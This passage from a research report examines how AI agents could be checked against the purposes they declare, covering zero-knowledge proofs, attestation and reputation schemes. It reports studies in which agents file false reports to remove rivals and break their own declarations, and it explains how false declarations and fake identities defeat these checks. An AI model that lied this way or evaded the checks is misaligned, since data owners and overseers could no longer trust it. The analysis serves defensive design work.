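None of the twelve attacks is a lie about purpose, and the certificate would not reveal such a lie. Zhou deliberately leaves an agent's memory and its users' instructions out of the hash because they change with every task. An agent with tools for search and e-mail therefore keeps a valid certificate when its instructions change from a safety review to a sales campaign.

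### A valid proof about a false attribute

Zero-knowledge proofs can also apply to attributes directly. *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández, 2026) proposes that an agent prove that its request satisfies a policy without revealing the private attributes the decision depends on. In AIngram, an agent could use such a proof to show that it meets a record's terms while keeping its profile secret.

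Let a be the agent's attributes, q its request and c the context, such as the state of the system. The agent publishes its identifier and fingerprints of q and c. It then proves that it knows the secret key behind the identifier, that q and c match their fingerprints, and that

> P(a, q, c) = 1

where P is the policy predicate. The verifier learns that all these conditions hold but never sees a.

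Suppose the policy excludes marketing and a marketing agent makes a request. With its true purpose, P is 0 and the agent can't produce a proof. So its operator enters "research" as the purpose. P is now 1, the other conditions still hold, and the software generates a proof that passes verification. The cryptography has worked correctly, because the proof shows only that the agent knows a set of values that satisfies the policy. The definition doesn't require those values to be true or to have been confirmed by anyone else.

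This guarantee is conditional in the same way as that of Johnson's filter, except that the declaration is hidden. The secrecy may make a false declaration slightly harder to investigate. AIngram stores the false profile, so someone can later compare it with the agent's conduct. But if several combinations of attributes satisfy a complicated policy, an investigator might not be able to tell from the proof which combination the operator claimed.

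The obvious fix is to also require the agent to prove that a trusted issuer signed the attributes. In one version of Zhou's certificates, the agent proves that it holds a valid signature and that the hidden attributes meet a condition. Checking the proof takes about 14 milliseconds. This prevents a marketing agent from writing "research" into its own profile, but as with any credential, the proof is only as reliable as the issuer.

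Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández built a prototype of part of their model. It took 0.35 seconds to create a proof and 0.31 seconds to check it, including the time to start the program. They emphasise that the agent may afterwards do something other than what the proof authorised, and suggest closing this gap with evidence from the moment of execution, such as attestation.

### Code, location and purpose

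Attestation can establish which code is running, and also which model version if the model runs inside the attested environment. If the model runs on a provider's servers, the relying party has to trust the provider's claim about the version unless the provider attests those servers.

The measurement can cover more than the program. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) describes a check before every run that compares the agent's model, its tools and a hash of its standing instructions with approved values. So far the check exists only in a simulation, where it runs in the same process as the agent and produces no signed reports. The system also doesn't repeat the check for agents in another organisation that later receive the request.

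Location is harder to attest, because an attestation can identify a particular chip, but someone has to know where the chip is. If a cloud company confirms that the machine is in its Frankfurt data centre, this is decent evidence for a relying party that trusts the company. *Entity Attestation Token (EAT) Profile for Autonomous AI Agents* (Messous, 2026), an individual draft submitted to the IETF, proposes a standard format for attesting AI agents. It includes geography as a limit on where an agent may operate, which doesn't show where the agent actually is.

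In one of Messous's examples, an agent attests its model's hash and its data retention policy before it uses a protected service. Even if the same hardware signs both, the hash describes the running software, while the retention policy is a promise unless the attested code itself deletes the data on time.

Attestation cannot establish an agent's purpose. An agent with the same code, model and tools can summarise a drug's side effects for a safety study or for a sales brochure, with only its prompt and memory differing. Keeping the standing instructions constant would help a little, but an instruction such as "help the user with research on this drug" would also allow marketing work.

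Some designs try to verify something closer to an agent's purpose. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) argues that, besides verifying hardware, organisations must verify which tools an agent can call and which classes of data it can reach. This narrows what the agent can do, so an agent without an e-mail tool can't send advertisements itself. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) presents AEGIS, a system for supercomputers that attests whether an agent's observed actions stay within limits derived from its authorised job. AEGIS could expose a research agent that starts reading files unrelated to its study. But an agent that reads only the permitted files would pass, even if its operator later gives the findings to the sales team.

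### Turning a promise into a constraint

A data owner may not need to know a requester's purpose if the requester never gets the data. The owner can instead release the data only into an attested environment whose code performs the permitted computation and nothing else. Google already runs such systems. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin et al., 2025) describes one that gathers statistics on how people use AI tools. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao et al., 2026) extends it to training the models behind Android's keyboard.

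In the keyboard system, a phone encrypts its data and attaches an access policy. The policy contains the full text of the program that may process the data and the hashes of the software that runs it. A key service, which also runs in a TEE, gives the decryption key only to an environment that attests to exactly this program. Before uploading, the phone checks that the policy and the key service's software appear in a public log. Because the log is public, outsiders can read the program, and Google can't quietly show different phones different policies.

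The program also adds random noise during training, a technique called differential privacy, which limits how much the finished model can reveal about any one contributor. Google's analysts receive the model but can't read the uploads. Their intentions don't affect what they can do with the raw data, so nobody has to believe a declared purpose.

These restrictions did not make the data less useful. For a Japanese model, the new system used 17.8 million uploads collected in about six days, while its predecessor had reached 8.5 million devices in 38 days. An English model took three weeks to train instead of two months and met a privacy limit three times as strict, with no loss in typing speed. But the largest models trained this way so far have 10 million parameters, far fewer than the language models that agents use.

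AIngram could apply the same idea to the drug-safety record. If the record's contributor permitted only a program that counts reported interactions for each drug, an advertiser that declared itself a research institute would get the counts but not the record. *Trustworthy Execution of Industrial Agents* (2026) gives an engineering example in which the owner of data on a material permits heat-flow calculations but forbids exporting the raw values, so the system returns only results such as the maximum temperature and pressure drop.

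Someone has to inspect the permitted program, which is a problem if its owner wants to keep it secret. *Confidential Attestation* (2020) proposes a small checker inside the TEE that confirms the secret program contains the required protections before running it. This can work for rules that are visible in code, such as a ban on sending data over the network. It is much less suitable for a language model with open-ended instructions, because nobody can tell from its code or weights what it will include in its next answer.

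Cheu and colleagues acknowledge that the environment may also leak information about the data through the length of encrypted messages, the timing of a program and its pattern of memory access. They assume that the chip maker and the system's operator don't collude. Their system erases keys after a set time, but outsiders can't verify that it does so on schedule.

Even without leaks, the constraint ends when results leave the environment. In Daly and colleagues' system, the program releases its results unencrypted, and its author is responsible for anonymizing them. Differential privacy protects the people whose data is used, but it doesn't limit what the recipient does with the result. If the counts show that patients often stop taking a rival's drug, that is as useful to the sales team as to the safety researchers.

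The data owner can reduce this risk by letting less information leave the environment, but agents can then do less. Most agents subscribe to AIngram to read new records and use them in their work. If the environment lets an agent quote a record in its answer, the operator has the text and can use it for anything.

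## How reputation scores work

Once a data owner hands over a full record, attestation can't control what the recipient does with it. But the owner can still decide whether that recipient gets the next record, and a reputation system bases that decision on past conduct.

Suppose a research agent receives the drug-safety record from AIngram, and the contributor later finds the record's text in an advertising e-mail and reports the agent. The system adds the report to the agent's history, lowers its score and stops sending it sensitive material. This doesn't undo the first disclosure, but the risk of losing access gives an operator that wants more records a reason not to misuse them. The political scientist Robert Axelrod called this effect the "shadow of the future".

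### The Beta score

Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, gave such scores a statistical basis. Each dealing with an agent is either good or bad, and p is the unknown probability that the next one will be good. Before any reports arrive, a beta distribution describes how plausible each value of p is. Its density is proportional to

> p^(α−1) × (1−p)^(β−1)

The numbers α and β express the system's initial opinion. If both are 1, all values of p are equally plausible.

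Suppose the agent then receives v good and f bad reports. For a given p, the probability of this record is proportional to p^v × (1−p)^f. Bayes' rule multiplies the two expressions:

> p^(α+v−1) × (1−p)^(β+f−1)

This is another beta distribution, with α+v in place of α and β+f in place of β. The mean of a beta distribution is its first parameter divided by the sum of both, so

> score = (α + v) / (α + β + v + f)

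With α = β = 1, an agent with no reports scores 0.5. A single good report raises that score only to 0.67, because one report is weak evidence. An agent with seven good reports and one bad one scores 8/10 = 0.8.

The formula assumes that p stays the same, but an operator can replace an agent's model or instructions at any time. Jøsang and Ismail therefore let old reports fade by multiplying their weight by a fixed factor whenever a new one arrives. Suppose an agent receives 25 good reports and then five bad ones. Its score is still 0.81 without fading, but drops to 0.56 with a factor of 0.9. The drawback is that old misconduct fades too. With the same factor, a bad report loses nine tenths of its weight after 22 further reports.

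*Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026) applies the Beta score to language-model agents that negotiate repeatedly. The model's only role in scoring is to count good and bad events in the public transcript, and ordinary code computes the score from those counts. The negotiating agent can read its scores but not change them. This prevents a persuasive conversation from changing a score directly, although the count still depends on the model's judgement.

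### Weighing the reporters

A report is itself a declaration, and the reporter may be lying. Jøsang and Ismail discount each report according to the reporter's reputation, so a reporter with no record has no influence.

*The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, by Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, applies this idea to a whole file-sharing network. Each participant divides one unit of trust among those who have served it well. A participant's overall trust is the sum of the shares it receives, each multiplied by the giver's overall trust, so praise from a trusted participant counts for more. The algorithm repeats this calculation until the values settle. A small part of the trust always goes to a few participants chosen in advance, such as the network's founders, so that a ring of accomplices who praise only each other can't trap it all. In simulations, bad files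 fell to around 10% of downloads, even when malicious participants acting separately made up most of the network. The method assumes that participants who supply good files also report honestly. Kamvar and colleagues tested an attack on this assumption, in which one group supplies good files and uses the trust it earns to vouch for a second group that supplies bad ones.

### False reports by language-model agents

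The assumption is especially doubtful when agents compete with the agents they report on. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, studied this in three simulated environments:

- *Social media:* Each agent advertises a product, and 64 simulated users vote for their favourite posts. The rules, adapted from Meta's advertising policies, forbid deceptive claims.
- *Chatbots:* Two agents answer the same request, and five simulated users choose the better answer. The rules are adapted from OpenAI's policies.
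- *Fishing:* Agents catch fish from a shared lake that starts with 3,000. The fish reproduce, but overfishing can wipe them out. The rules are adapted from a United Nations code for responsible fisheries.

Each run lasted up to 15 rounds, and half the agents were bad. Ye and Steinhardt created some of the bad agents by training a model further on bad advice and insecure code, both unrelated to the three environments. They created others with prompts alone. One prompt told the agent to win at all costs, a second hinted at misusing reports, and a third ordered it to misuse them.

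At first, a single report was enough to remove the accused agent, which then earned nothing more. The specially trained bad agents broke the rules more often than good agents. In the social media and chatbot environments, they also filed many false reports against competitors without having been trained to. Good agents were removed almost as fast as bad ones.

In the fishing environment, the same models' reports were mostly accurate. According to Ye and Steinhardt, this is because a rival who overfishes reduces everyone's catch, so agents benefit from reporting accurately. In the other two environments, any rival takes votes, whether or not it follows the rules. Some of the bad agents, but none of the good ones, also wrote in their reasoning that a report could eliminate a competitor.

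The chatbot prompt may have encouraged this, because it included an instruction for every agent to consider its place on the leaderboard and whether to report its last opponent. But the good agents received the same prompt, and the paper describes no similar instruction in the social media environment.

### Five ways of handling a report

Ye and Steinhardt compared five mechanisms in 12 settings, pairing each of three environments with each of four kinds of bad agent. They measured how well each mechanism removes bad agents while sparing good ones. A value of 1 is no better than removing agents at random, and higher is better.

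| Mechanism | Response to a report | Worst result | Best result | Settings in which it ranked first or second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Remove the accused | 0.74 | 3.14 | 0 |
| Checked | Remove the accused if a check confirms the report | 0.92 | 5.07 | 3 |
| Backfire | The same, but remove the reporter if the check rejects it | 0.72 | 6.83 | 6 |
| RepVote | Weight the report by the reporter's score before deciding whether to check | 1.25 | 7.65 | 4 |
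| EscRepVote | The same, with a growing penalty for each false report | 1.77 | 4.47 | 11 |

The checker is a small language model that is given the accused agent's posts, answers or catches from the last three rounds, but not its private reasoning.

RepVote gives each agent a Beta score for its reports about rivals, where v is the number of reports confirmed by a check and f is the number rejected. When an agent reports a rival, the system adds the reporter's score to the rival's suspicion total, and it runs a check once the total reaches two thirds. New agents start with a score of two thirds, so a single report from one of them triggers a check. An agent with many false reports has a lower score, so it can trigger a check only if other agents also report the same rival.

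Backfire came first in five settings, more than any other mechanism. In all five, the prompts had hinted at or ordered false reports, and Backfire directly removes agents that file them. But it also removes good agents that make an honest mistake, and it did worse than chance against the specially trained chatbots. EscRepVote came first in only four settings but never did badly, so it is the safer choice for a platform that doesn't know what kind of bad agent to expect. In eight settings, it also needed less checking than Checked.

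Small differences in these results mean little. Ye and Steinhardt got 2.76 for one EscRepVote setting in the main test, which used eight runs, and 3.40 when they repeated it with four.

### How the penalty grows

RepVote and EscRepVote both start with α = 2 and β = 1. EscRepVote also has a penalty factor k = 3, so the first false report counts as three bad reports, the second as six and the third as nine:

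> RepVote score = (2 + v) / (3 + v + f)
>
> EscRepVote score = (2 + v) / (3 + v + 3 × (1 + 2 + … + f))

An agent that files one valid report and then two false ones fares as follows:

| Reports so far | RepVote | EscRepVote |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2/3 = 0.67 | 2/3 = 0.67 |
| One valid | 3/4 = 0.75 | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| One valid, one false | 3/5 = 0.60 | 3/7 = 0.43 |
| One valid, two false | 3/6 = 0.50 | 3/13 = 0.23 |

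To get back to 0.67, the agent needs three more valid reports under RepVote and 17 under EscRepVote. This difference matters when a bad agent mixes true reports with false ones to protect its score. By Ye and Steinhardt's formulas, an agent that files 300 reports can stay at 0.67 or above with up to 100 false ones under RepVote, but only nine under EscRepVote.

The growing penalty eventually lowers honest agents' scores too. Suppose the check rejects 5% of an honest agent's reports because the agent or the check makes mistakes. The agent's EscRepVote score is 0.68 after 100 reports but only 0.20 after 1,000. Runs of 15 rounds are too short to show this. Giving old reports less weight would help the honest agent, but it would also help a dishonest agent that waits between lies.

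The study's scores measure how reliably agents report on others, not whether their declared purposes are true. An agent that posts deceptive advertisements but reports its rivals accurately keeps a high score, and the system removes it only if other agents report it. For AIngram, the study is therefore mainly useful as a guide to handling accusations.

### A game with declarations and memory

A second experiment comes closer to testing misdeclaration because it compares what agents announce with what they do. In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues (2026) describe a game for 20 agents that all run on GPT-5 mini. Each agent builds industry and an army, may attack its neighbours, and draws on a shared natural resource. If it runs out, everyone loses. Before each turn, an agent can announce whom it will attack next, or that it will attack nobody.

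The researchers varied whether agents could make declarations, whether the prompt explicitly allowed lying, and whether agents saw a summary of how truthful each neighbour had been. They counted a declaration as a lie if the agent then did something other than what it had declared. 44% of declarations were lies when the prompt did not explicitly allow lying, and 65% were when it did. Most lies were empty threats or attacks on a different target from the one announced. Promising peace and then attacking was rare, at about 0.4% to 2% of declarations.

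Remembering how truthful neighbours had been had little effect on the overall rate of lying, but it made broken promises of peace even rarer. It also helped the group survive, as 13% of games with declarations ended in collapse without this memory and none did with it. When the prompt did not permit lying, memory raised the share of the natural stock left at the end from 40% to 54%. The number of attacks barely changed.

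The lie rates probably overstate deliberate deception. An agent may announce an attack honestly and then change its plan after seeing its neighbours' new strength. The game also used a single model, and its instructions falsely stated that agents could restore the natural stock.

Even so, the result is a warning for reputation systems. Agents made false declarations about as often as before, although the game detected every broken declaration automatically, without relying on anyone to file a report. A data owner would know much less about what recipients do.

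### Limiting access by score

Johnson suggests making subscription privileges depend on reputation but does not specify a rule. A simple one for AIngram would cap the handling level an agent may claim:

> effective level = the lower of the declared level and the cap for the agent's score

The caps below are invented for illustration. They use the Beta score with α = β = 1.

| Score | Highest level allowed | Good reports needed, if there are no bad ones |
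|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | 1 | – |
| 0.5 to below 0.8 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.8 to below 0.9 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.9 to below 0.95 | 4 | 8 |
| 0.95 or more | 5 | 18 |

A new agent that falsely declares level 5 would receive records only up to level 2. If an agent with 18 good reports gets a bad one, its score falls to 0.90 and its cap falls to level 4. The cap limits the damage from a false declaration but doesn't check whether the declaration is true. An agent whose systems are fit only for level 1 could still reach level 5 if nobody complains.

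A cap on the handling level also doesn't change the other four policy conditions, so a marketing agent could still declare "mixed" and receive less sensitive records that are closed to marketing. The system could extend the rule so that agents with low scores receive no records with a marketing or research opt-out. This would keep out some dishonest agents, but also honest newcomers.

A reputation score should measure the conduct that matters for the access decision. In *Deliberative Curation*, Johnson (2026) proposes a reputation system that combines Beta scores with EigenTrust for knowledge bases such as AIngram. An agent gains reputation when reviewers accept its contributions or when its vote matches the final decision. In a simulation with 100 agents and many bad participants, weighting votes by reputation raised the precision of decisions by 6.9 percentage points. This result is encouraging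 for reviewing, but a high reviewing score doesn't show that an agent will store patient records carefully.

*AgentReputation* (2026) argues against using a single score for all contexts. It proposes keeping separate evidence for each kind of task and recording how strict each check was. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) warns that an agent with a high overall reputation may not be trustworthy enough for a particular high-stakes task. It proposes capping the value of low-trust agents' transactions and requiring oversight of those agents.

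Johnson also points out that many agents keep no memory from one interaction to the next. An agent may have no record that the system punished it, so it can't learn from it. The system has to enforce the restriction itself, and any deterrence depends on the operator noticing.

### Misuse that nobody reports

A reputation score only works if someone can observe breaches. On an auction site, a buyer knows whether the parcel arrived and contained the right item. A contributor to AIngram usually can't see what a recipient does with a record. If a drug company copies the record into its own marketing database, the misuse happens inside the company's systems, so it goes unreported.

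Better reporting between agents doesn't reveal misconduct that the caller can't see. *Internet 3.0* (Krishanamachari and Rajesh, 2025) proposes that agents regularly publish signed summaries of their dealings with the agents they call, covering the number of calls and successes, quality, speed, cost and risk. The agent that received the calls can confirm their number, and the system examines a random 1% to 5% of the relationships more closely. These checks could expose a caller that invents calls. But the caller can judge only the service it receives, so an agent that summarises a medical record perfectly and secretly keeps a copy would still earn a good report.

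A lack of complaints is therefore hard to interpret. Suppose a system counts every delivery without a complaint as good conduct, and an agent misuses all 100 records it receives but only two of the breaches are discovered. With 98 good reports and two bad ones, the agent scores 0.97, while an honest agent with 100 good reports scores 0.99. Both would qualify for level 5 in the table above.

The system could instead ignore silence and count only reports. The dishonest agent then scores 0.25. But the honest agent stays at 0.5, because nobody can confirm that it did not misuse the data, and two false accusations would lower its score to 0.25 too. Weighting each accusation by the accuser's reputation helps only if someone can establish which accusations are true.

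People may also keep quiet about bad conduct they do see. Yu and Singh, in *Distributed Reputation Management for Electronic Commerce*, cite research that found that almost all eBay ratings were positive. Buyers' and sellers' ratings of each other were also closely correlated, which suggests that users returned favours and retaliated against complaints. A contributor that depends on a large drug company might hesitate to report that company's agent for similar reasons.

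Ye and Steinhardt acknowledge that the reports in their experiments were voluntary and sparse. They suggest requiring each agent to occasionally review another agent chosen at random. That could work for public posts, but to review data handling, the agent would need access to the recipient's systems, as in an audit.

### Newcomers without a record

New agents have no past conduct to judge, so a reputation system has to assign them a starting score. In EigenTrust, newcomers start with a trust value of zero, and the system directs 10% of downloads to participants with no trust to give newcomers a chance. Newcomers start at 0.5 in Jøsang and Ismail's system and at 0.67 in RepVote.

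A low starting score shuts out honest newcomers, while a high one encourages agents with bad records to return under a new name. With the caps above, an agent that has fallen to level 1 would regain level 2 by taking a new name.

Johnson prefers a gradual start, as do Krishanamachari and Rajesh. In *Deliberative Curation*, a newcomer's contributions go into a separate queue for extra scrutiny, and the newcomer may not review other agents' work until it has a track record. Krishanamachari and Rajesh let a new identity's influence grow over several reporting periods, or faster if it has stronger evidence such as attestation. For access to data, a gradual start would mean letting a new agent see only harmless records at first. But good conduct with harmless records is weak evidence of how an agent will treat sensitive ones, because it has little reason to misuse the harmless ones.

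### Small favours before a large betrayal

An agent can also behave well for a while to earn the trust it needs for one large breach. Jøsang and Ismail describe three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had good ratings, which they had built by rating each other and making honest sales. The buyer became suspicious just before paying, and the sale fell through.

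One remedy is to weight each report by the value of the transaction, which Jøsang and Ismail allow for. Suppose a seller completes 50 small honest sales and then commits one large fraud. If all reports count equally, the seller's score falls only from 0.98 to 0.96 after the fraud. If each small sale counts as 0.1 and the fraud as 10, it falls from 0.86 to 0.35, because the small sales raise the score less and the fraud lowers it more.

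AIngram could weight reports by the sensitivity of the record, so that an agent couldn't reach level 5 quickly by handling only level 1 records. But every agent would still have to receive its first level 5 record before showing how it treats one. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) describes a more cautious approach in ERC-8004, a blockchain-based identity and reputation system for agents. Clients' ratings are enough for low-stakes tasks, but high-stakes tasks need stronger evidence, such as attestation or repeating the work, backed by a deposit.

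The threat of a lower score also deters only operators that want to keep using the system. An advertiser that needs only one set of patient records may be willing to give up its agent's reputation to get them.

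## Replaceable and duplicate identities

An advertiser loses little by abandoning a reputation if it can register a new agent the next day. This is called an identity reset, or whitewashing. An operator can also run several agents at once and have them praise each other or accuse a rival. Both tactics can make a reputation score unreliable even when its formula is sound, because the score is attached to an identity that the operator can replace or duplicate.

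An agent whose score falls below a newcomer's can return under a new name, so the newcomer's score is in effect the lowest that any agent has to keep.

### Why newcomers pay dues

Friedman and Resnick, in *The Social Costs of Cheap Pseudonyms*, describe a convention that can keep people honest even when new names are free. Newcomers "pay their dues" by accepting poor treatment from established members until they have a good record of their own. Someone who cheats and returns under a new name then has to pay the dues again. Cheating doesn't pay if

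> gain from one betrayal ≤ value of an established identity − value of a new identity

Suppose an agent could sell a set of records for $1,000, and full access is worth $100 a month more to it than a newcomer's access. To deter the sale, the system has to restrict newcomers for at least ten months, ignoring interest. Honest newcomers wait just as long, because nobody can tell them from cheats returning under new identities.

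It would be better to welcome newcomers and punish only cheats, but Friedman and Resnick proved in 2001 that this can't work much better. In their model, members of a large group meet at random, again and again. They have finite lives, can change their identities, and occasionally make mistakes. Under these assumptions, no equilibrium sustains significantly more cooperation than the one with dues. (An equilibrium is a set of strategies from which nobody gains by departing alone.)

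The mistakes matter because a group whose members never cheated by accident could threaten to stop cooperating altogether as soon as anyone cheats. If people sometimes cheat by accident, carrying out that threat would soon end cooperation for everyone.

The theorem assumes that people can change names freely. *Cheap Pseudonyms*, a set of seminar slides on the paper, lists two ways to limit name changes: charging for identifiers, and having people commit to one identifier. A fee lets a system trust newcomers sooner, but keeps out people with little to gain. A free identifier that each person can get only once would not exclude them, but someone has to make sure that nobody gets two.

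### Counting participants without an authority

Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002), which gave Sybil identities their name, showed that computers can hardly ever verify among themselves that different identities belong to different computers. In his model, computers know each other only through messages on a shared network, where every message arrives and nobody can block anyone else's. These conditions are more favorable than those on the real internet, which makes his negative result stronger.

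Two identities can show that they belong to different computers only by doing something that one computer could not do alone. For instance, a tester can send each of them a puzzle that takes a lot of computation to solve and almost none to check, with a short deadline. Douceur proved that such tests have four weaknesses:

- *Unequal power:* An attacker with 50 times the computing power of the weakest honest participant can pass as 50 participants.
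- *Tests at different times:* A single computer can pass any number of tests one after another, with a new name each time.
- *Vouching:* If q accepted identities are enough to vouch for a new one, an attacker with q identities can bring in as many more as it likes.
- *Uncoordinated testers:* If the honest participants don't all test at the same time, even the weakest attacker can obtain |C|/q identities, rounded down, where |C| is the number of honest participants. With 1,000 of them and ten vouchers required, that makes 100.

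Unequal computing power is a particular problem for AI agents. A company that rents cloud servers may have thousands of times as much as a hobbyist, so if the hobbyist can gain access once by solving a puzzle, the company can gain access thousands of times.

The solution is an authority that vouches for identities, though it need not be an official register. Douceur points out that systems which identify computers by internet address, domain name or a key in the hardware already depend, often implicitly, on whoever issues these identifiers. Such an authority limits duplicates only to the extent that it keeps identifiers scarce, so domain names do little to limit them because they are cheap.

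### What a better formula can't fix

*Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* (Cheng and Friedman, 2005) shows a limit on designing reputation formulas to ignore false identities that a system can't keep out. As the computer scientist Traupman summarises the result, every system with symmetric reputation is theoretically vulnerable to Sybil attacks. Reputation is symmetric if scores stay the same when participants swap names, so that only the pattern of reports counts. The result excludes systems that give everyone the same score, which are useless.

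An attacker can create a false copy of every participant in the network and have the copies rate each other exactly as the originals do. The copy of the best-rated participant then has the same pattern of ratings around it as the original. A symmetric formula scores participants only by that pattern, so it must give both the same score.

An asymmetric formula treats some participants differently from the start, for example by measuring trust from one data owner's point of view. Cheng and Friedman proved that some formulas of this kind are Sybil-proof, as Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021) note in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems*. One approach treats trust as a flow through a network of pipes. If a hospital gives a university 5 units of trust, and the university gives an agent 2, the agent receives at most 2. Creating a thousand fake identities would not add to the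 agent's trust, because the hospital's trust can reach them only through the agent.

EigenTrust is also asymmetric, because its founders choose the first trusted participants, though this alone does not make it Sybil-proof. A Beta score that counts everyone's reports equally is symmetric. The protection burdens honest newcomers, much as Friedman and Resnick's dues do, because a newcomer whom nobody in the hospital's network knows receives no trust.

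### Honest service or a single betrayal

An agent that can escape its record may still prefer to keep it. Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, model this choice by treating reputation as capital, something that takes work to build and brings in business later. It has two parts, the score F and its maturity M, which measures how much evidence supports the score. Together they determine v, the value of the business that customers entrust to the agent in each period. The agent then chooses between two courses:

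- *Honest service:* It earns a fee, f × v, pays for good work and keeps its reputation.
- *Betrayal:* It takes a share θ of the business entrusted to it, θ × v, pays a reset cost and starts again as a newcomer.

Gatta and colleagues set f at 6% and θ at 70% in their baseline. Suppose an agent handles $1,000 of business per period, a reset costs $50, and income loses 10% of its value for each period the agent has to wait. The fees from honest service are then worth

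> $60 / (1 − 0.9) = $600

Betrayal brings in $700. Subtracting $50 for the reset and adding the roughly $5 the agent will earn as a newcomer with a hundredth of the business leaves about $655, so betrayal pays. The table varies one assumption at a time. The dollar amounts are invented, but the calculations follow the paper's formulas for the limiting case in which reputation doesn't change from one period to the next.

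| Situation | Honest service for ever | One betrayal and a reset |
|---|---|---|
| Starting case | $600 | $655 |
| Reset costs $150 | $600 | $555 |
| Income loses only 5% per period | $1,200 | $661 |
| Agent handles only $200 per period | $120 | $95 |
| Stake of 10% of the business | $570 | $555 |
| Stake of 20% of the business | $540 | $455 |

This limiting case somewhat overstates the incentive to be honest, because it leaves out the cost of good work and assumes that a newcomer never rebuilds its business. If newcomers can recover quickly, betrayal is more attractive than the table shows.

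The row for $200 shows that a better reputation gives an agent more to steal as well as more to lose. In the paper's starting case, the agent stays honest while it handles less than about $446 per period and betrays its customers once it handles more. If a data owner releases the most sensitive records to the agents with the best scores, the agents best placed to steal may therefore also have the most to gain from it.

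Gatta and colleagues also compare a forced reset, which makes a cheating agent start again under a new identity, with letting the agent continue under its damaged one. For a well-established agent, the reset is usually the stronger deterrent, because an agent that keeps its old identity also keeps the maturity of its record and therefore some of its business. A platform should therefore close the account of an agent that has betrayed its customers, even though the operator can open another.

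### What a stake costs honest agents

In the table, depositing 10% of the business as a stake is enough to make honesty more profitable than cheating. But the money can't earn anything elsewhere while it is deposited. If this costs 3% of the stake per period, as assumed in the table, a 10% stake lowers the value of honest service by 5%, and a 20% stake by 10%. Agents that would never have cheated bear this cost too.

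In the model, a larger stake also hurts customers, because honest agents put less effort into their work when each additional piece of business ties up more money and so earns them less. Gatta and colleagues therefore recommend the smallest stake that still deters betrayal, and suggest paying interest on it. They leave open what happens if holding the stake costs more than the fee brings in, but suspect that the stake could then make honesty unprofitable.

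In the model, a betrayal always damages the agent's reputation and forfeits the stake. This assumption is reasonable for an agent that steals its customers' money, but not for one that secretly misuses data. If only 2% of breaches are discovered, a $200 stake costs a dishonest operator $4 per breach on average. The right size for the stake is also hard to determine because a patient's record has no obvious market price.

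### ERC-8004, a public registry of agents

ERC-8004 keeps its records on blockchains, which are public ledgers that no single party controls. Its registry opened on the Ethereum blockchain on 29 January 2026. Anyone can register an agent for a small transaction fee and rate other people's agents. According to Ethereum's draft specification, Sybil attacks remain possible, and others are expected to build more careful reputation systems on top of the public ratings.

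*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* examined every registration and rating on Ethereum and two other blockchains, BNB Smart Chain (BSC) and Base, up to 13 May 2026:

| | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a service address | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybil identities | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
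| Rated agents with no valid ratings once flagged ones are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of manipulating an agent's score | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Most of the 173,473 registrations are thus placeholders. On Ethereum, 53% don't point to any file. The figures count service addresses that the agents' files declare, although the study's summary calls these addresses "live", so the share of agents that would answer a request may be even lower. The placeholders show how easy it is to register an identity here, though reserving a name for later is not misconduct.

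Owners can also transfer an agent's identity. The ratings stay with the identity, so a buyer can acquire a good record without earning it.

### Moving a score for less than a cent

The registry summarizes an agent's ratings as a plain average, and a rating can be almost any number. The most-rated agent in the study had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9, and one more rating of about −155,000 would bring that average to zero. The draft specification allowed only scores from 0 to 100 and required each reviewer to have the agent's permission, but the version in use has neither rule. Under the permission rule, though, an agent could block reviews from customers who were likely to complain.

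Limiting the range would help less than one might expect. If an agent has n ratings with an average of m, the number of perfect ratings it needs to reach an average of 90 is

> k = n × (90 − m) / (100 − 90), rounded up

An agent with four ratings that average 80 needs four more ratings. The median agent in the study needed only one, so the median cost of manipulation is the transaction fee for one rating.

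On Base, the median agent with traceable payments had received $0.70, about 259 times the cost of an attack. Both sums are tiny, so probably few people have lost much to false ratings so far. The ratio would be more worrying if agents with good scores began to receive valuable data.

### How sure the Sybil figures are

The registry forbids owners to rate their own agents, but an owner can do so from a new address. A new address usually can't pay transaction fees until someone sends it money, so the study traced each reviewer back to the first address that had funded it and flagged reviewers whose trails led to the same source.

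A shared first funder is good evidence of a common source of money but weaker evidence of common control, because two strangers could each receive their first funds from the same cryptocurrency exchange. The study excludes automated contracts as funders but describes no similar exclusion for exchanges, and it gives no error rate. The method can also miss Sybil identities if their operator funds each one from a different source.

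The behaviour of some groups makes coordination much more likely. On BSC, 20 reviewers with a common funder wrote 21,863 ratings, about three quarters of all ratings on that blockchain, and 73% of their ratings were exactly 70. On Base, the study separately traced 80 addresses to one operator through a contract. Each address gave a score of 100 to ten agents, and 79 of the addresses were never active again.

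Coordinated ratings may not be meant to promote an agent. Among agents that also had other ratings, the flagged ratings raised the median Ethereum agent's score by 11 points but lowered the median BSC agent's by 9. Some of the groups may be platforms that rate agents automatically, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Even if many of the flags are wrong, the ratings are a poor guide to customers' experience. On each blockchain, at least 98.7% of the ratings included neither proof of payment nor a link to a task.

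The study recommends requiring such evidence and limiting the influence of each funding source. Requiring payment would make a false rating more expensive, but perhaps not by much, because an operator that pays its own agent gets most of the money back.

ERC-8004 also provides for a separate registry of independent checks on agents' work. That registry had not opened on any of the three blockchains when the study was written, and it is unclear whether it has opened since. The draft specification leaves any penalties for careless validators to separate systems.

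### Whether an agent has a self to rate

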